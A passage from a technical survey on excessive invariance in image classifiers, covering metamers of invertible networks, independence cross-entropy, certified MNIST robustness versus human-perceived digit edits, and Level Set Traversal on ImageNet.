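Suppose a metamer has the logits of a 7 but looks like the 3 that supplied its nuisance variables. The classifier is too invariant relative to the 7, because the content has changed and the logits have not. It is also too sensitive relative to the 3, because its answer has changed even though the content is still a 3. If the metamer also lies within ε of the 3, it meets both definitions.

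This weakens the ResNet-152 check somewhat, because adjusting a photograph until its logits match a target is also a standard way to make perturbation-based examples, and a person would see little difference between the result and the starting photograph. The check shows that unwanted images lie in or near the invariance sets of an ordinary network, but not that too much invariance describes the failure better than too much sensitivity. The distinction matters more for defences. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that a classifier that holds its answer constant within a fixed distance can become too invariant, and later attacks on certified classifiers confirmed this.

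### The information that cross-entropy leaves unused

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label y. Jacobsen and colleagues trace the excessive invariance to this loss, and they use mutual information to explain why. The mutual information I(y; z) is the number of bits by which knowing z reduces the uncertainty about y. A bijective network loses no information, so the logits z_s and the nuisance variables z_n together contain everything that the image reveals about its label. The chain rule of mutual information splits this total in two ways. Counting the logits first gives

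I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s),

and counting the nuisance variables first gives

I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n).

The vertical bar means "given": I(y; z_n | z_s) is what the nuisance variables add for someone who already knows the logits.

In a toy example of this problem, the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each input consists of two numbers, p for a marker pixel and q for the shape of a digit. In the training data, both always equal the label. A network with the code z_s = p and z_n = q has I(y; z_s) = 1 bit, which is the maximum. Cross-entropy rewards only this term, so it does not push the network to use q. If the marker later becomes random, the network is right only half the time, even though q still determines the label.

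The remedy is to penalise I(y; z_n) as well. Jacobsen and colleagues add a nuisance classifier, which tries to predict the label from z_n and gives the correct label a probability r(y | z_n). The independence cross-entropy loss is the average of

−log p(y | z_s) + log r(y | z_n).

The nuisance classifier is trained to maximize this, and the main network is trained to minimize it. The main network therefore has to make the label predictable from z_s but not from z_n. Because the network is bijective, it can't remove the label from z_n by deleting information. Another term, a likelihood under a prior in which the variables are independent, encourages z_s and z_n to be independent.

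On MNIST, networks trained with the two losses had similar test errors. With cross-entropy, a classifier given only the network's nuisance variables recognised digits more accurately than the logits did, but with the new loss it did poorly. Metamers from the new network differed from the original in the style of the digit but no longer changed which digit it was.

### shiftMNIST

Jacobsen and colleagues made two altered versions of MNIST, called shiftMNIST, to test whether the new loss helps when a cue fails. In the binary version, each training image has one extra pixel whose position identifies the digit, and the test images lack this pixel. In the textured version, each digit has its own type of background texture during training, and the test images pair digits and textures at random.

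On binary shiftMNIST, an ordinary ResNet trained with cross-entropy misclassified 73.8 per cent of the test images, although the digits were intact. The fully invertible RevNet misclassified 57.1 per cent with cross-entropy and 34.7 per cent with independence cross-entropy. On the textured version, errors with cross-entropy reached 87 per cent, and the paper reports an improvement of around 28 per cent with the new loss. Since networks of this kind learn plain MNIST almost perfectly, the 34.7 per cent error means that the RevNet trained with the new loss still relied heavily on the pixel.

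Jacobsen and colleagues prove that the logits still contain all the information about the label after such a shift, under three assumptions: the nuisance variables contain no information about the label in training, the shift does not make them more informative, and knowing them does not make the logits more informative. The proof uses the split that counts the nuisance variables first. If I(y; z_n) = 0, then I(y; x) = I(y; z_s | z_n), which by the third assumption is at most I(y; z_s).

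Mutual information cannot be negative, so the first two assumptions together force I(y; z_n) to be zero after the shift too. *Adversarial Examples* (2019), a set of reading notes on the paper, calls this a strong constraint. The toy dataset shows how it can fail. Suppose the code is z_s = p and z_n = q − p, which a single coupling block can compute. In training, p and q are equal, so z_n is always 0 and reveals nothing about the label. The logit predicts the label perfectly, so the new loss does not penalize this code, even though the logit still ignores the shape. Once p is random, z_n = 1 occurs only with label 1 and z_n = −1 only with label 0, so the nuisance variable becomes informative and the theorem no longer applies.

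The same example shows that metameric sampling can miss contradictory inputs in an invariance set. The codes (p, q) and (p, q − p) have the same logit, so their invariance sets are identical. If we combine the logit of the input (0, 0) with the nuisance variable of (1, 1), the first code gives the metamer (0, 1), whose shape contradicts its marker. The second code gives (0, 0) again, whose shape and marker agree. The harmless metamers on MNIST therefore don't prove that the new network's invariance sets contain no other digits. The lower error on shiftMNIST is better evidence that the logits had changed.

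### Does the simplified readout matter?

For a bijective network, the argument changes little if the logits are a linear function of the whole code instead of a part of it. Suppose the logits are Wh, where h is the code and W is a matrix with C independent rows. One can always add d − C rows to make W a square, invertible matrix. Multiplying h by this matrix gives another bijective code whose first C numbers are the logits. A linear readout therefore has the same kind of invariance sets, and one can compute them just as exactly.

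The readout of an ordinary network also ignores part of its input. *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (2026) describes the invisible subspace of a linear readout: adding any vector from it to the features leaves every class probability the same. ResNet-152 has 2,048 features before its 1,000 logits, and probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so its invisible subspace has at least 1,049 dimensions. But there may be no input image that produces the altered features. An ordinary network also discards information in earlier layers and has no nuisance variables from which to recover it. The exact construction works only for bijective networks, and evidence for other networks has to come from searches like the one on ResNet-152.

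### Codes that never occur together

Metameric sampling combines the logits of one image with the nuisance variables of another. If the two were independent across real images, the metamers would follow the data distribution. After training with cross-entropy they are far from independent, because both contain information about the class. A code with the logits of a 7 and the nuisance variables of a 3 would practically never arise from a real digit, so the network had no training examples like it.

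The logits of real images reveal a good deal about those images, although Jacobsen and colleagues concluded from their metamers that logits hold only a small part of what people use to tell classes apart. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an image generator to reconstruct photographs of 64 by 64 pixels from only the ImageNet logits of ResNet-152 and another classifier. The reconstructions generally preserved colours, textures and backgrounds, but lost details such as the exact number of objects and whether the image was mirrored. They were closer to the original when the ResNet had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to withstand small malicious changes. Four people compared 64 pairs of reconstructions and preferred those from the adversarially trained ResNet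 76.5 per cent of the time.

These results are compatible because they concern different parts of the same sets. The generator was trained on natural images, so it produced a natural-looking image that fits the logits, while metameric sampling isn't biased toward natural images. An invariance set can contain pictures of almost anything even if the natural photographs in it mostly resemble one another. Later work uses generative samplers to find realistic members of the sets, which tests the region between arbitrary images and natural photographs.

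Unusual codes also cause numerical problems. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) showed that a network can be invertible in theory but fail to invert on a computer. If an affine block multiplies a number by 0.1, its inverse multiplies that number and any rounding error in it by 10, so eight such blocks turn an error of 10⁻⁸ into an error of 1. An affine classifier of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, had 89 per cent test accuracy and an infinite reconstruction error. A similar classifier whose blocks only added had a reconstruction error of 0.043, and mild penalties during training stabilised both kinds. The risk is greatest for inputs unlike the training data. Glow, an affine network that generates images, reconstructed ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs well but failed on every image of random noise.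 One should therefore run a metamer forwards through the classifier again and check its logits before relying on it.

### Is the loss to blame?

Cross-entropy permits a network to ignore useful features but doesn't determine which ones it ignores. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, attribute the choice to standard training's tendency to find simple solutions. They stacked an MNIST digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph, so that one class had a 0 above a car and the other a 1 above a truck. Either half was enough to predict the label. When they shuffled the digits between test images, the networks' predictions became no better than chance, and when they shuffled the photographs, the predictions hardly changed. Using both cues would have put the decision boundary further from the data and made the network more robust. Neither adversarial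 training nor averaging several networks reliably fixed the problem on their datasets.

The amount of training data also matters. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the complexity of a rule and how well it predicts the labels. Their theory predicts that networks move from simple shortcuts to more complex features as the dataset grows, but only when the gain in prediction outweighs the added complexity. On binary shiftMNIST, the extra pixel already predicts every training label, so by this reasoning more images of the same kind would not stop the network from relying on it.

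*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) provides the most direct recent evidence that the loss matters. A generative classifier learns how likely each input is within each class, p(x | y), and picks the class that makes the input most likely, taking into account how common each class is. Because it has to model the whole input, it cannot stop learning once one cue predicts the label. The paper compares networks of the same architecture and size, trained with different objectives to recognise toxic comments. On the group of comments where each network did worst, accuracy was 35.7 per cent with the standard objective and 61.4 per cent with the generative one. Training the standard network to predict the text regardless of class as well made no difference, so the benefit did not come from modelling text as such. However, the generative objective reduced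 overall accuracy on ordinary test comments from 91.4 to 79.8 per cent.

Generative training doesn't always help, either. In a simplified problem with linear classifiers, the generative method almost ignored a misleading cue when the reliable feature had little noise. When the researchers increased that noise fourfold, it did worse than the standard method on both ordinary and shifted data. None of these experiments measured invariance sets, but they show that the training objective affects which cues a network uses. ShiftMNIST also tests that part of the explanation.

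Networks trained with other losses can also discard information in their output layer. Self-supervised networks often learn from a contrastive loss, which compares altered copies of images instead of using labels. *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) examines the directions that a linear output layer ignores when trained with such a loss. Features from those directions alone generalised better than the layer's output on every dataset tested except ImageNet.

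### Later versions of the remedy

Independence cross-entropy needs a bijective network, and Jacobsen and colleagues showed its benefits only on variants of MNIST. *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck* (Jeong, Yu and colleagues, 2023) drops the bijectivity requirement. The encoder produces one representation for classification and a separate nuisance representation, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct the image from both. As with independence cross-entropy, an opposing classifier discourages the encoder from leaving class information in the nuisance representation. The method works with ordinary architectures, but the reconstruction is only approximate, so the two representations no longer describe an exact invariance set.

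The gains were clear on small images but modest on large ones. On CIFAR-10 photographs with the most severe blur, noise and similar damage, the error fell from 26.5 to 19.5 per cent. For a small vision transformer on ImageNet, the error stayed at 25.1 per cent on normal photographs and fell from 80.3 to 77.7 per cent on sketches. Another option is an invertible network that is itself a generative classifier. *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (Ardizzone, 2020) notes that such networks usually lose considerable accuracy, and proposes an objective that trades some of their generative quality for better classification.

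Some methods train on data from several environments and penalise features whose relation to the label varies between them. These penalties can also suppress useful features, which *DivIL* (2025) calls "over-invariance".

*Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) proposes a cheaper route that keeps an ordinary classifier. By Bayes' rule, maximising p(x | y) amounts to minimising

−log p(y | x) + log p(y),

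where p(y) is the average probability that the network gives to class y over the data. This loss is strictly proper, which means that only the true probabilities of the labels minimise it. On binary shiftMNIST, however, a network that reads nothing but the extra pixel already gives the true probabilities for every training image. It would reach the minimum of this loss, as it does with ordinary cross-entropy, without looking at the digit.

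## Certified MNIST classifiers: constant predictions across different digits

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same label to every input within some distance of a chosen one. For images, this distance is usually the largest change in any single pixel, called the ℓ∞ distance. MNIST pixel values run from 0 for blank paper to 1 for full ink. The images within ℓ∞ distance ε of an image x form a cube, which the literature calls a ball of radius ε. A certificate proves that the whole ball lies inside one decision region, so if the output is the label, the ball is part of the invariance set of x.

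*Robust Privacy* (2026) divides the methods into deterministic ones, which overestimate how far the network's output can vary, and probabilistic ones, which may fail with a small probability that the user chooses. The usual score is certified accuracy, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines as the share of validation images for which a verifier proves robustness within the ball. The verifier compares every prediction with the label of the central image, and nobody checks what the other images in the ball show.

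These balls can contain an image of a different digit, even though they take up a tiny fraction of the space of all images. Around a purely black-and-white digit, a radius of 0.4 lets each pixel vary over 0.4 of its full range, so the ball takes up 0.4⁷⁸⁴ of the space, or about 10⁻³¹².

### Proving that a ball has one label

Interval bound propagation is a deterministic method that takes little compute. It passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values. If each entry of a layer's input h is within r of a midpoint m, then each entry of the output Wh + b is within |W|r of Wm + b, where m and r are vectors compared entry by entry and |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the method applies it to both ends of each range.

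The two-unit network f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1 is small enough to certify by hand. Let the label be the sign of f, and take the point (2, 1) with a radius of 0.4. Then x₁ lies between 1.6 and 2.4 and x₂ between 0.6 and 1.4, so f lies between 1.2 and 2.8 and the label is constant. With a radius of 1.1, the lower bound on f falls to −0.1 and the proof fails. The label does change within this radius, since f(0.9, −0.1) = −0.1.

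In larger networks, the ranges are often much too wide, because the method treats units as if they varied independently. One remedy is to train the network to keep them narrow. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with tighter linear bounds, similar to those in PREMAP. CROWN-IBP computes a lower bound on how far the correct logit exceeds each of the others, and trains the network to raise that bound. On MNIST, it failed to certify 7.02 per cent of test images at a radius of 0.3 and 12.06 per cent at 0.4. The best earlier results with interval bounds alone were 8.55 and 15.01 per cent.

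### Editing a digit inside its ball

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) asked whether the label should be constant in such a ball. They looked for invariance-based adversarial examples, in which a person sees a different digit but the classifier's label stays the same.

The automated attack starts from a test digit and looks for a training image of another class that is similar after small adjustments such as shifts and rotations. It then moves each pixel of the test digit towards that image by at most ε. The attack does not use the classifier. If the classifier is certified on the ε-ball around the test digit, its prediction for the modified image must be the same as for the original.

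With ε = 0.4, an edit can fade ink from 1 to 0.6 and darken blank paper from 0 to 0.4. The new strokes are still fainter than the faded old ones, so the attack is most likely to succeed between digits that already share most of their strokes. For example, adding some grey to the left side of a 3 is enough to turn it into an 8.

The attack and the human study grew out of *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, in which 40 people labelled 100 images, half of them unmodified. In the 2020 study, Tramèr and colleagues also made some edits by hand with a pixel editor. They measured how often an edit led people to change their label:

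| Edit | Radius 0.3 | Radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 21% | 39% |
| By hand | 26% | 88% |

They then tested a CROWN-IBP network with a certified accuracy of 87 per cent at radius 0.4. Its predictions matched human labels on only about 60 per cent of the automated edits (60 in the paper's introduction, 63 in its results section). On 50 edits made by hand, agreement fell to 12 per cent.

The certificates were valid, and they largely explain these numbers. A classifier that labels every original correctly and never changes its answer agrees with people exactly when an edit leaves their label unchanged. Its agreement would be 61 per cent on the automated edits and 12 per cent on those made by hand.

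By the same reasoning, if the 50 digits were typical of MNIST, a classifier that always agreed with people could have a certified accuracy of at most 12 per cent at radius 0.4. At radius 0.3, the hand-made edits imply a limit of 74 per cent, well below the 93 per cent that CROWN-IBP reached. These limits are rough, because the samples are small and some edited digits are ambiguous.

### The case for a trade-off

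The theoretical argument assumes an oracle that assigns the true label to any image. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with another label. If a distance is not aligned, there are images x, x₁ and x₂ such that

- x and x₁ have the same true label, and x₂ has a different one;
- x₂ is at least as close to x as x₁ is.

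If x₂ shows a different digit from x and is no farther from x than x₁ is, every ball around x that contains x₁ also contains x₂. A classifier that is correct at x and constant on such a ball must be wrong at x₂. A ball small enough to exclude x₂ also excludes x₁, so the certificate does not cover x₁.

The ℓ∞ distance does not match human judgement of similarity. Moving a digit two pixels to the left changes some pixels from full ink to blank paper, a distance of about 1, but turning a 3 into an 8 can require a distance of only 0.4. *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, a paper on adversarial training, considers a related problem: an image in a dataset may lie closer to a member of another class than to its own class.

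A perfect classifier is still possible under this argument. It would give x₁ the same label as x and x₂ a different label, so it would fail the robustness test for the ball despite making no errors. A classifier therefore cannot be both constant on a ball and correct everywhere in it if the ball contains images with different true labels.

Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Given an aligned distance and one labelled example per class, one can classify any image perfectly by giving it the label of the nearest example. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, setting the distance to 0 for two images with the same label and 1 for all other pairs produces an aligned distance.

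They attribute training's tendency to find excessively invariant classifiers to overly robust features, which are properties of the data that predict the label but remain stable under changes that alter what a person sees. In a simplified model, every training input is a pair of numbers (y, 3y), where the label y is 1 or −1. People judge by the sign of the first number, and an edit may change each number by up to 1.5. A classifier that uses the sign of the second number has 100 per cent certified accuracy, because no allowed edit to a training input can change that sign. Using the first number, as people do, gives a certified accuracy of zero, because an edit can turn 1 into −0.5. Training for certified accuracy therefore selects the classifier that ignores the number people use. On the input (−0.5, 3), that classifier outputs 1, while people answer −1.

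A classifier that rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 before applying an ordinary network would have a similar feature on MNIST. On black-and-white digits, rounding erases every change smaller than 0.5. The classifier's certified accuracy at radius 0.49 would therefore equal its ordinary accuracy, and it would misclassify every image that such an edit had turned into a different digit. Real MNIST digits have some grey pixels at the edges of strokes, so the certificates would cover fewer of them.

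### The grey image

At a radius of 0.5, certification breaks down for a simpler reason. Let every pixel of an image G equal 0.5. Any pixel value v between 0 and 1 satisfies

|v − 0.5| ≤ 0.5,

so G lies within ℓ∞ distance 0.5 of every image. If a 3 and an 8 both had correct certificates at this radius, the classifier would have to label G as both 3 and 8. All the images with correct certificates at radius 0.5 must therefore belong to a single class, which limits certified accuracy to about 11 per cent on the MNIST test set, the share of its most common digit.

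Two balls can also overlap at smaller radii. If two images are a distance D apart, their average is D/2 from each, so the balls share a point once the radius reaches D/2. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the closest MNIST training images of different classes are 0.737 apart. The balls around these two images meet at a radius of about 0.37, so the images cannot both have correct certificates at 0.4. The closest test and training images of different classes are 0.812 apart, so their balls are just separate at 0.4.

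Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that accuracy and robustness are compatible in principle. They prove that if different classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that is also constant within r of every data point. This classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. If an input is within r of a 3, then by the triangle inequality it is at least r from every other class, so the classifier outputs 3 (a tie is possible only at exactly r).

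The edited digits do not contradict their theorem, which requires correct answers only at the data points. The classes are fairly far apart in the original MNIST images. But if the data also include every edited image that people recognise as a digit, an 8 can lie within 0.4 of a 3, which is too close for the theorem to apply at that radius. The nearest-member classifier, built from the original images, would label that 8 as a 3.

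### Is the distance at fault?

The misread digits can be taken as evidence against ℓ∞ balls, and not against robustness itself. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, make this case. They point out that robust accuracy measures stability, not correctness, and that adding noise to a photograph can change its pixels as much as turning it into a picture of something else. They propose to measure a change δ by how far it moves the image x towards known images x̃ of other classes:

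threat(δ) = max over x̃ of max(δ · (x̃ − x), 0) / (β ‖x̃ − x‖²).

Here ‖x̃ − x‖ is the straight-line distance, and β is a scaling factor set to one half. Changes that don't lead towards another class have a low threat, however large they are.

An idealised version of the threat measure uses the true boundaries between classes instead of known images. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that with this version, a perfect classifier is fully robust up to a threat of 1, so stability and correctness no longer conflict. But computing it requires knowing the true label of every image, as the result on aligned distances suggests.

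They tested the practical version on ImageNet with 150 kinds of image damage, such as blur, noise and compression. A limit on the new measure could admit most of the damage and exclude changes that replace a photograph with one from another class. No ℓ∞ limit could do both. But replacing a whole photograph is a much cruder change than adding a few strokes to a 3.

The practical measure would not exclude the edited digits either, at least on purely black-and-white images. Suppose x and x̃ differ in n pixels. Then ‖x̃ − x‖² = n, and a change of at most 0.4 per pixel gives δ · (x̃ − x) ≤ 0.4n. With β = ½, the threat is at most 0.4n/(0.5n) = 0.8. The whole ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.4, including every successful edit, is therefore within the threat limit of 1 that Muthukumar and colleagues used on ImageNet.

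Another option is to learn a distance from human judgements of similarity, but the learned distances are neural networks and have adversarial examples too. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes two fixes: R-LPIPS uses adversarial training, and LipSim provides certificates. Certifying a learned distance still requires a simpler distance to define the ball in which the certificate holds.

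The problem also arises at much smaller radii. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their best CIFAR-10 classifier with changes of at most 8/255, or about 0.03. The attack succeeded on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three people and GPT-4 then labelled the attacked images, and the researchers used these labels to judge 727 of them invalid because the original class was no longer recognisable. In 39 per cent of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same supposedly wrong class as the classifier.

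Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about 90 per cent on the whole attacked test set, close to where they predict classifiers will plateau as networks and datasets grow. The estimate is tentative because the three people tested were all members of the research team. Yang and colleagues found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are 0.212 apart, which is almost seven times the attack radius. So large gaps between the images in a dataset do not guarantee that a small ball around one of them contains only one class.

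### Training against both errors

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, kept the ℓ∞ distance but added edited digits to the training set. They generated 500 of these digits with the automated attack and asked ten people to label them. They tested MNIST networks on ordinary attacks with ε = 0.3 and on 100 digits that Tramèr and colleagues had edited by hand.

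| Training | Clean digits | Ordinary attacks | Edited digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary attacks only | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary attacks, then edited digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both at once gave the best compromise, but no network was best at both. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the standard network on edited digits labelled by the attack algorithm instead of people, its accuracy on clean digits fell to 7.9 per cent. The two attack tests used only 100 images each, so every percentage in the last two columns could easily be off by several points. These percentages also come from attacks rather than certificates, so a stronger attack might lower them.

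Work on certified training still uses MNIST at a radius of 0.3. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) finds that several methods, including plain interval bounds, reach nearly the same combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy when well tuned. It concludes that these methods have probably reached a performance limit and urges caution about reported gains. The human study is another reason for caution, since some of the remaining images may have a different digit within a radius of 0.3.

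Certificates around test images also leave most of a decision region unexamined. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to one class with more than 90 per cent confidence. They started from random noise, followed the gradient until the confidence passed this threshold, and measured how many dimensions the resulting images varied in. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, but even the most robust networks generally had sets with far more dimensions than the photographs.

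Two features of the method complicate this comparison. The random starting images already vary in every direction, so samples that stop soon after the start will too. Robust networks are also less confident, typically assigning 60 to 70 per cent confidence to photographs they classify correctly, so a 90 per cent threshold excludes many real photographs from their sets. Salvatore and colleagues argue that robustness requires much smaller sets, closer to human concepts. Ball certificates do not encourage smaller sets, because they require a network to keep its label constant near the data but do not limit how far the region with that label extends beyond it.

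## ImageNet classifiers: paths of constant confidence between unlike images

In 2023, Balasubramanian and colleagues developed Level Set Traversal, a method for finding out how far a region of high confidence extends beyond a small ball. It needs only the gradients of an ordinary classifier, so it works on standard networks as well as invertible ones. The method starts from a source image, such as a goose, and moves toward a target image of another class, such as a dog, while keeping the network's confidence in "goose" high. If it gets close to the target, the result is an image that people see as a dog and the network confidently labels a goose, along with a connected path of high-confidence images leading there from the source.

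### The algorithm

Let x be the current image, x_t the target, and p(x) the probability that the network gives to the source's class. Each round of the algorithm has six steps:

1. Compute the difference Δ = x_t − x, which points straight at the target.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss −log p(x). The confidence falls fastest in this direction.
3. Subtract from Δ its component along g. This leaves Δ − cg, where c = (g · Δ)/‖g‖².
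4. Move x by η times this remainder. The remainder is perpendicular to the gradient, so the confidence stays constant to first order.
5. Move x slightly against the gradient, by −εg, changing no pixel value by more than ε. This restores confidence lost in the previous step.
6. If the confidence is now more than δ below the source's, stop and return the image from the round before. Otherwise start again, for up to m rounds.

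On ImageNet, the researchers used η = 0.01, ε = 0.002, δ = 0.2 and m = 400, with pixel values between 0 and 1. In the paper's numbered listing, the fifth step adds each correction to the previous ones and caps the total, but in the text it computes each correction afresh and smooths the corrections with a moving average.

A function of two inputs is simple enough to work through one round by hand. Let p(x) = e^(−(x₁² + x₂²)/10), so the loss is (x₁² + x₂²)/10 and the level sets are circles around the origin. The starting point is (1, 0), where the confidence is 0.9048, and the target is (0, 4), where it is 0.20. Let η = 0.05 and ε = 0.1.

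- The difference is Δ = (−1, 4) and the gradient is g = (0.2, 0).
- The coefficient is c = −0.2/0.04 = −5, so cg = (−1, 0) and the remainder is (0, 4).
- A step of 0.05 times the remainder leads to (1, 0.2), where the confidence is 0.9012.
- The correction −0.1g = (−0.02, 0) leads to (0.98, 0.2), where the confidence is 0.9048 again.

With very small steps and no need for corrections, the walk would follow the circle to (0, 1) and stop. There, the target lies straight along the gradient, so nothing remains after the subtraction. This is the point on the circle nearest the target, but it is still 3 units away.

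A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels leaves the walk far more room to move, because the subtraction removes only one direction out of 150,528. Without subtraction or correction, each round would close 1 per cent of the remaining distance, so 37 per cent would be left after every 100 rounds. On 500 photographs, the average distance to the target, measured as root-mean-square error (RMSE, a typical difference per pixel value), was 0.141 after 100 rounds, 0.052 after 200, 0.019 after 300 and 0.008 after 400. The distance therefore shrank to 37, 37 and 42 per cent of its previous value, almost as fast as it would have without subtraction or correction. For most of its length, the walk is close to a plain cross-fade from one photograph to the other, with small adjustments that keep the confidence up.

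The adjustments are small but necessary. When Balasubramanian and colleagues left out the fifth step, the outputs were 0.093 from their targets on average, probably because many walks stopped early after confidence fell too far. A correction one tenth of the usual size reduced the distance to 0.007.

### Results on ImageNet

For the main experiment, the researchers took about 1,000 source photographs and, for each, five target photographs from other classes. They tested the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the small vision transformer DeiT-S. For each architecture, they compared a normally trained network with one adversarially trained against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value.

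| Network | Distance from target (RMSE) | Largest pixel difference | Confidence at the source | Average on straight paths | Average over triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 0.029 | 0.746 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, normal | 0.011 | 0.116 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarial | 0.046 | 0.821 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

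For the normal ResNet-50, an RMSE of 0.008 is about two of the 255 steps between black and white, so the outputs look practically identical to the targets. The researchers judged the likeness by distance measures and by eye, without a panel of viewers. With the adversarially trained DeiT-S, the outputs show traces of the source image but still look much more like the target. A batch of 100 walks took about 100 seconds on one graphics processor.

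The method's name is slightly misleading, because the walk stays in a superlevel set rather than a level set. The fifth step pushes the confidence up in every round, and the sixth stops the walk only if the confidence falls more than 0.2 below the source's. In two of the four networks, the average confidence along the straight paths was higher than at the source. The walk also controls only one of the network's 1,000 probabilities. This makes little difference when the confidence is 0.99, because the other 999 share the remaining 0.01, but at 0.76 they share 0.24 and can vary considerably.

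### Straight paths and stars

The walk can bend, so Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues also checked the straight line from each source image to its output, which consists of blends of the two images in varying proportions. Their slides, *Exploring Blind Spots of Vision Models*, give the example of a goose that the normal ResNet-50 recognises with a confidence of 0.997. The target is a Scottish terrier, to which the network gives a "goose" confidence of 0. The confidence in "goose" stayed high along the entire line from the goose to an output that looks like the terrier. It drops rapidly if the line continues even slightly beyond the output.

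The researchers found such lines for all the targets they tried, so they describe the superlevel set as having a star-like substructure. A set is star-like if it contains a centre from which the straight line to every other point in the set stays inside the set. A five-pointed star is star-like but not convex, because the line between two of its tips leaves the star. The researchers suggest that the number of limbs is "plausibly as large as the number of images in all other classes". If so, the limbs would be hard to remove by training, because a fix for one pair of classes would leave the limbs between all other pairs.

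Any set of straight lines from one point is star-like, so the experiment does not determine the shape of the whole superlevel set. The outputs were also a special selection, because each walk had started from the photograph that serves as the centre. Sadasivan (2025), one of the paper's co-authors, uses the phrase "star-like paths" in the dissertation *Robustness, Detectability, and Data Privacy in AI*, which fits the evidence better.

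An experiment with ordinary targeted attacks shows that the whole set is not star-like around these photographs. A targeted attack slightly changes a photograph of a dog, say, so that the network labels it a goose. Balasubramanian and colleagues drew straight lines from such images to real photographs of the target class. Confidence in that class was high at both ends of each line, but the median over 1,000 pairs dropped to nearly zero in between. The lines therefore leave the superlevel set even though their ends lie in it. The definition requires only one centre, so some other image might still serve as one, but the researchers did not look for it.

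The two ends may still lie in the same connected piece of the set, even though confidence drops between them. *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison on GoogLeNet, an older ImageNet classifier, with 5,000 pairs of each kind. On lines between a real photograph and an adversarial one, the highest loss averaged 5.82, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.003. Between two real photographs of the same class, it averaged 2.27, or a confidence of about 0.10.

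They then took the image with the highest loss on a line, altered it slightly until its loss was low, and routed the path through it. If the loss was still high anywhere on the two new segments, they repeated the procedure there. In all the examples they tested, including paths between real and adversarial images, a short detour from the straight line kept the loss low. They also found such a path in an untrained network, so the existence of a path reveals little about what a network has learned.

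### Adversarial examples with a path attached

Level Set Traversal produces the same sort of image as a targeted attack, as did the adjustments that Jacobsen and colleagues made to photographs for ResNet-152. The example with circles shows why. An ideal walk halts when the target lies straight along the gradient, which is also the condition for a point of the level set to be nearer to the target than the level-set points around it. An attacker who starts from the dog and looks for the smallest change that gives it the goose's confidence is searching for the same kind of point.

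A targeted attack and Level Set Traversal can both produce images that are very close to the same photograph of a dog but that the classifier labels "goose" with similar confidence. The new finding is that confidence stays high along the straight line from the Level Set Traversal image to a real photograph of a goose, whereas it drops partway along the line from the attack's image. The small differences from the dog photograph must therefore be of a particular kind to keep confidence high in all the blends with the goose as well.

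Even a linear function has paths like this. Suppose that the score for "goose" is w · x. The image closest to the target x_t that has the same score as the source x_s is

x_t − (w · (x_t − x_s)/‖w‖²) w,

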